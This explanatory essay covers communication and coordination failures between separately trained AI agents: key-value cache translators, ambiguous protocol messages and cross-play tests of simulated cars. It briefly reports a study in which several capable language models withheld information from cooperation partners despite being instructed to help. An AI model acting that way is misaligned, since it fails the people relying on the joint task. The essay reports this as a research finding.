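Language models produce text slowly, and the text leaves out much of what the model has computed. Some researchers therefore pass one model's internal state directly to another model, usually in the form of its key-value cache. For each piece of text the model has read, the cache holds two lists of numbers at every layer, a key and a value. When the model processes later text, the keys determine how much weight each earlier piece gets, and the values determine what information that piece contributes.

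*Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment* (2026) notes that two separately trained models can't be expected to produce matching caches even for the same text, because differences at one layer feed into the next. Continuous codes have the same problem, so different models generally need some alignment, as *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains.

Similar models can sometimes communicate without a translator. *Think Before You Speak* (2026) mixed the caches of Qwen3 models of different sizes by simple interpolation, and the receiving model's performance improved. But the caches had to have the same dimensions, and the models divided text into the same pieces. The models also came from one developer, so the result provides little evidence about models from different companies.

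Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models*, built a translator for models that differ in all these respects. The sender reads one part of the evidence for a question and the receiver reads the rest. The translator first condenses both caches into a few summaries per layer. It then maps the sender's layers onto the receiver's, combines the summaries and calculates a correction for every position in the receiver's cache:

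$$C_R'=C_R+F_\theta(C_S,C_R).$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_R$ are the sender's and receiver's caches, and $F_\theta$ is the translator. Training adjusts only the translator, not the two language models, so that the receiver gives a higher probability to the correct answer.

The researchers tested all nine ordered pairings of a Qwen, a Gemma and a Llama model on five sets of questions. The translator averaged 52.4 points, compared with 48.9 when the models exchanged text, and it was 6.8 times faster. It scored higher than text on four of the five sets. Its gain over text was 6.4 points from Qwen to Llama, but there was no gain from Qwen to Gemma.

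These results show that different models can exchange vectors once someone has trained a translator for them, but not that they can understand each other without one. Ten models would need 90 translators, one for each direction between each pair. With a shared space like the one learned for a group of Gemma-2 models in *Latent Space Communication via K-V Cache Alignment*, they would need only 20, one into the space and one out of it for each model. Either way, the developers would have to give someone access to their models' internal states, and a new version of a model could make its translators out of date.

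Agents that exchange text avoid this work. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) describes text as independent of the model, though it loses some of the internal detail. People can also read text, so a developer can find a misunderstanding in a transcript much more easily than in a list of numbers.

### A valid message with two readings

Companies already connect agents through published protocols, such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent. A standard can specify the format of a message, how agents find each other and the words that report a task's status, but not the meaning of every value a developer puts in a message.

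Suppose an invented warehouse standard requires a task number, a status from a fixed list and a location given as two whole numbers. One company's robot sends:

`{"task": 17, "status": "completed", "cell": [2, 5]}`

Robots from different companies can interpret the same valid message differently. Suppose one robot reports that it has left a pallet at (2, 5), meaning row 2, column 5. The other robot puts the column first, so it looks in row 5, column 2. If each cell is a metre wide, that is about 4.2 metres from the pallet. The sender also reports the status "completed" when it has put the pallet down, but the receiver may take this to mean that the sender has left the aisle too.

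Checking the format won't reveal either mistake, and repeating the message won't help. If the second robot replies that it is going to [2, 5], the first will treat this as agreement. The robot needs to describe the place differently, such as "the second row from the door". A trial run could also miss the problem, because cells with equal row and column numbers, one in six on a six-by-six grid, read the same both ways.

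*The Collaboration Gap* recorded a mix-up over coordinate order between two copies of Grok 3. One gave positions as row and column without saying so, and the other read them as column and row. The start was at (1, 1) and the goal at (5, 5), so the agents could confirm both without noticing the difference. The first agent had also made a separate error by describing a cell wrongly.

A more detailed standard could state that the row comes first. *The Collaboration Gap* is right that no standard can cover every situation, but a standard doesn't have to be complete to prevent common errors. The paper also argues that nobody can force all parties to follow a standard. That depends on the market, since a company that wants its agents to work with others has a reason to comply.

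Standards also can't make agents share what they know. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) tested language models that were instructed to help and lost nothing by doing so. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked the skill to cooperate. But several capable models withheld information even though they gained nothing from it, and small rewards for sharing worked better for them than protocols did.

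### Cars from separate training runs

Separately trained agents are sometimes compatible. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to imitate human drivers in one city, then let them practise by self-play on a map of another. A car earned 1 point for reaching its destination and lost 0.75 for colliding or leaving the road. A penalty kept its driving close to the imitation policy.

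The researchers repeated the training with five seeds and paired cars from different runs. In the move from Boston to Singapore, cars at one stage of training reached their destinations 93.9 per cent of the time, whether they were paired with cars from their own run or from other runs. Across all the stages and the three pairs of cities they tested this way, the two success rates never differed by more than half a percentage point.

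Wang and colleagues credit the imitation policy and the penalty, which kept all the runs close to the same human style of driving. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. Cars trained from scratch reached about 99 per cent success in self-play. Testing those cars in cross-play would show how much the imitation mattered.

Other features of the task make it easier than a referential game. The cars send no messages, so they have no dedicated channel in which to develop a private code. Each car can see the positions and movements of nearby cars. The map determines which side of the road to use. Each car has its own destination, so it can often succeed without help.

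The test may also miss rare clashes. After training, less than 1 per cent of runs in Singapore ended in a failure involving a collision. If success depended on a shared convention in only 1 per cent of encounters, and strangers failed in half of those, their success rate would fall by 0.5 percentage points. That is hard to detect when success rates commonly differ by about one point between seeds.

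A second test suggests that the cars did learn some conventions. A trained car succeeded less often when it drove among cars that replayed recorded human journeys. Wang and colleagues attribute this to manoeuvres, such as merging, that rely on other cars to respond. But the recorded cars couldn't respond at all, so the result doesn't show that human drivers would misunderstand the trained car. All five runs also used one codebase and the same kind of training data, so the study doesn't show how well cars from two companies would coordinate.

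### How serious the problem could be

An agent can pass all its developer's tests and still fail when working with another company's agent. Misunderstanding between agents can therefore be a safety problem even when all the agents have the same goal. Measurements from the game with the light support the first claim. A developer that tested each program only with itself would have seen nearly perfect scores and missed the failures with other developers' programs.

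Predicting serious harm from results in games is an extrapolation. Hayler and colleagues point to a 2024 video in which two Waymo cars hesitate at a narrow passage because each tries to let the other go first. Yielding works well with human drivers, who usually go when given the chance, but two cars that both yield can block each other. The video shows that miscoordination occurs outside the laboratory, but the result was a delay, and both cars belonged to one company, which could fix the problem by changing its own software. If the cars came from two companies, both might separately decide that their own car should go first.

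*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites an analysis of seven software frameworks in which about 37 per cent of failures came from misalignment between agents. Each framework combines agents in one planned system, so the figure doesn't measure how often independent products fail to understand each other.

The main reply to the safety argument is that language, standards and adaptation already cover most practical cases. The evidence for language is fairly good. In free conversation, stronger models lose less by working together, and simple instructions reduce the loss further. Standards clearly help with whatever they define. But no one has measured what share of practical cases these remedies cover, so the claim that they cover most of them is also an extrapolation.

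The evidence on adaptation is mixed. In a ten-round game where partners can build up a signalling code as they play, the safe option earns 50 points and a perfect code earns 100. Copies of Grok 4.1 Fast that chose their own moves averaged 95.8. Programs written by different developers' models averaged only 25.5 when paired with each other, though they scored 96.3 when paired with themselves. Adding the shared principle raised the score for programs from different developers to 36.2, but lowered the Grok copies' score to 50, because they took the safe option every round and never built a code.

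The reply is therefore most convincing for agents that can ask questions and undo mistakes. Two office assistants that disagree about a meeting date, for example, can settle it with another message. The reply is weaker where agents can exchange only a brief signal, must take different roles or cannot undo a first mistake, as when two cars meet at speed. Developers could test those cases before release by running their agents together in a shared simulator, without revealing how they trained them.
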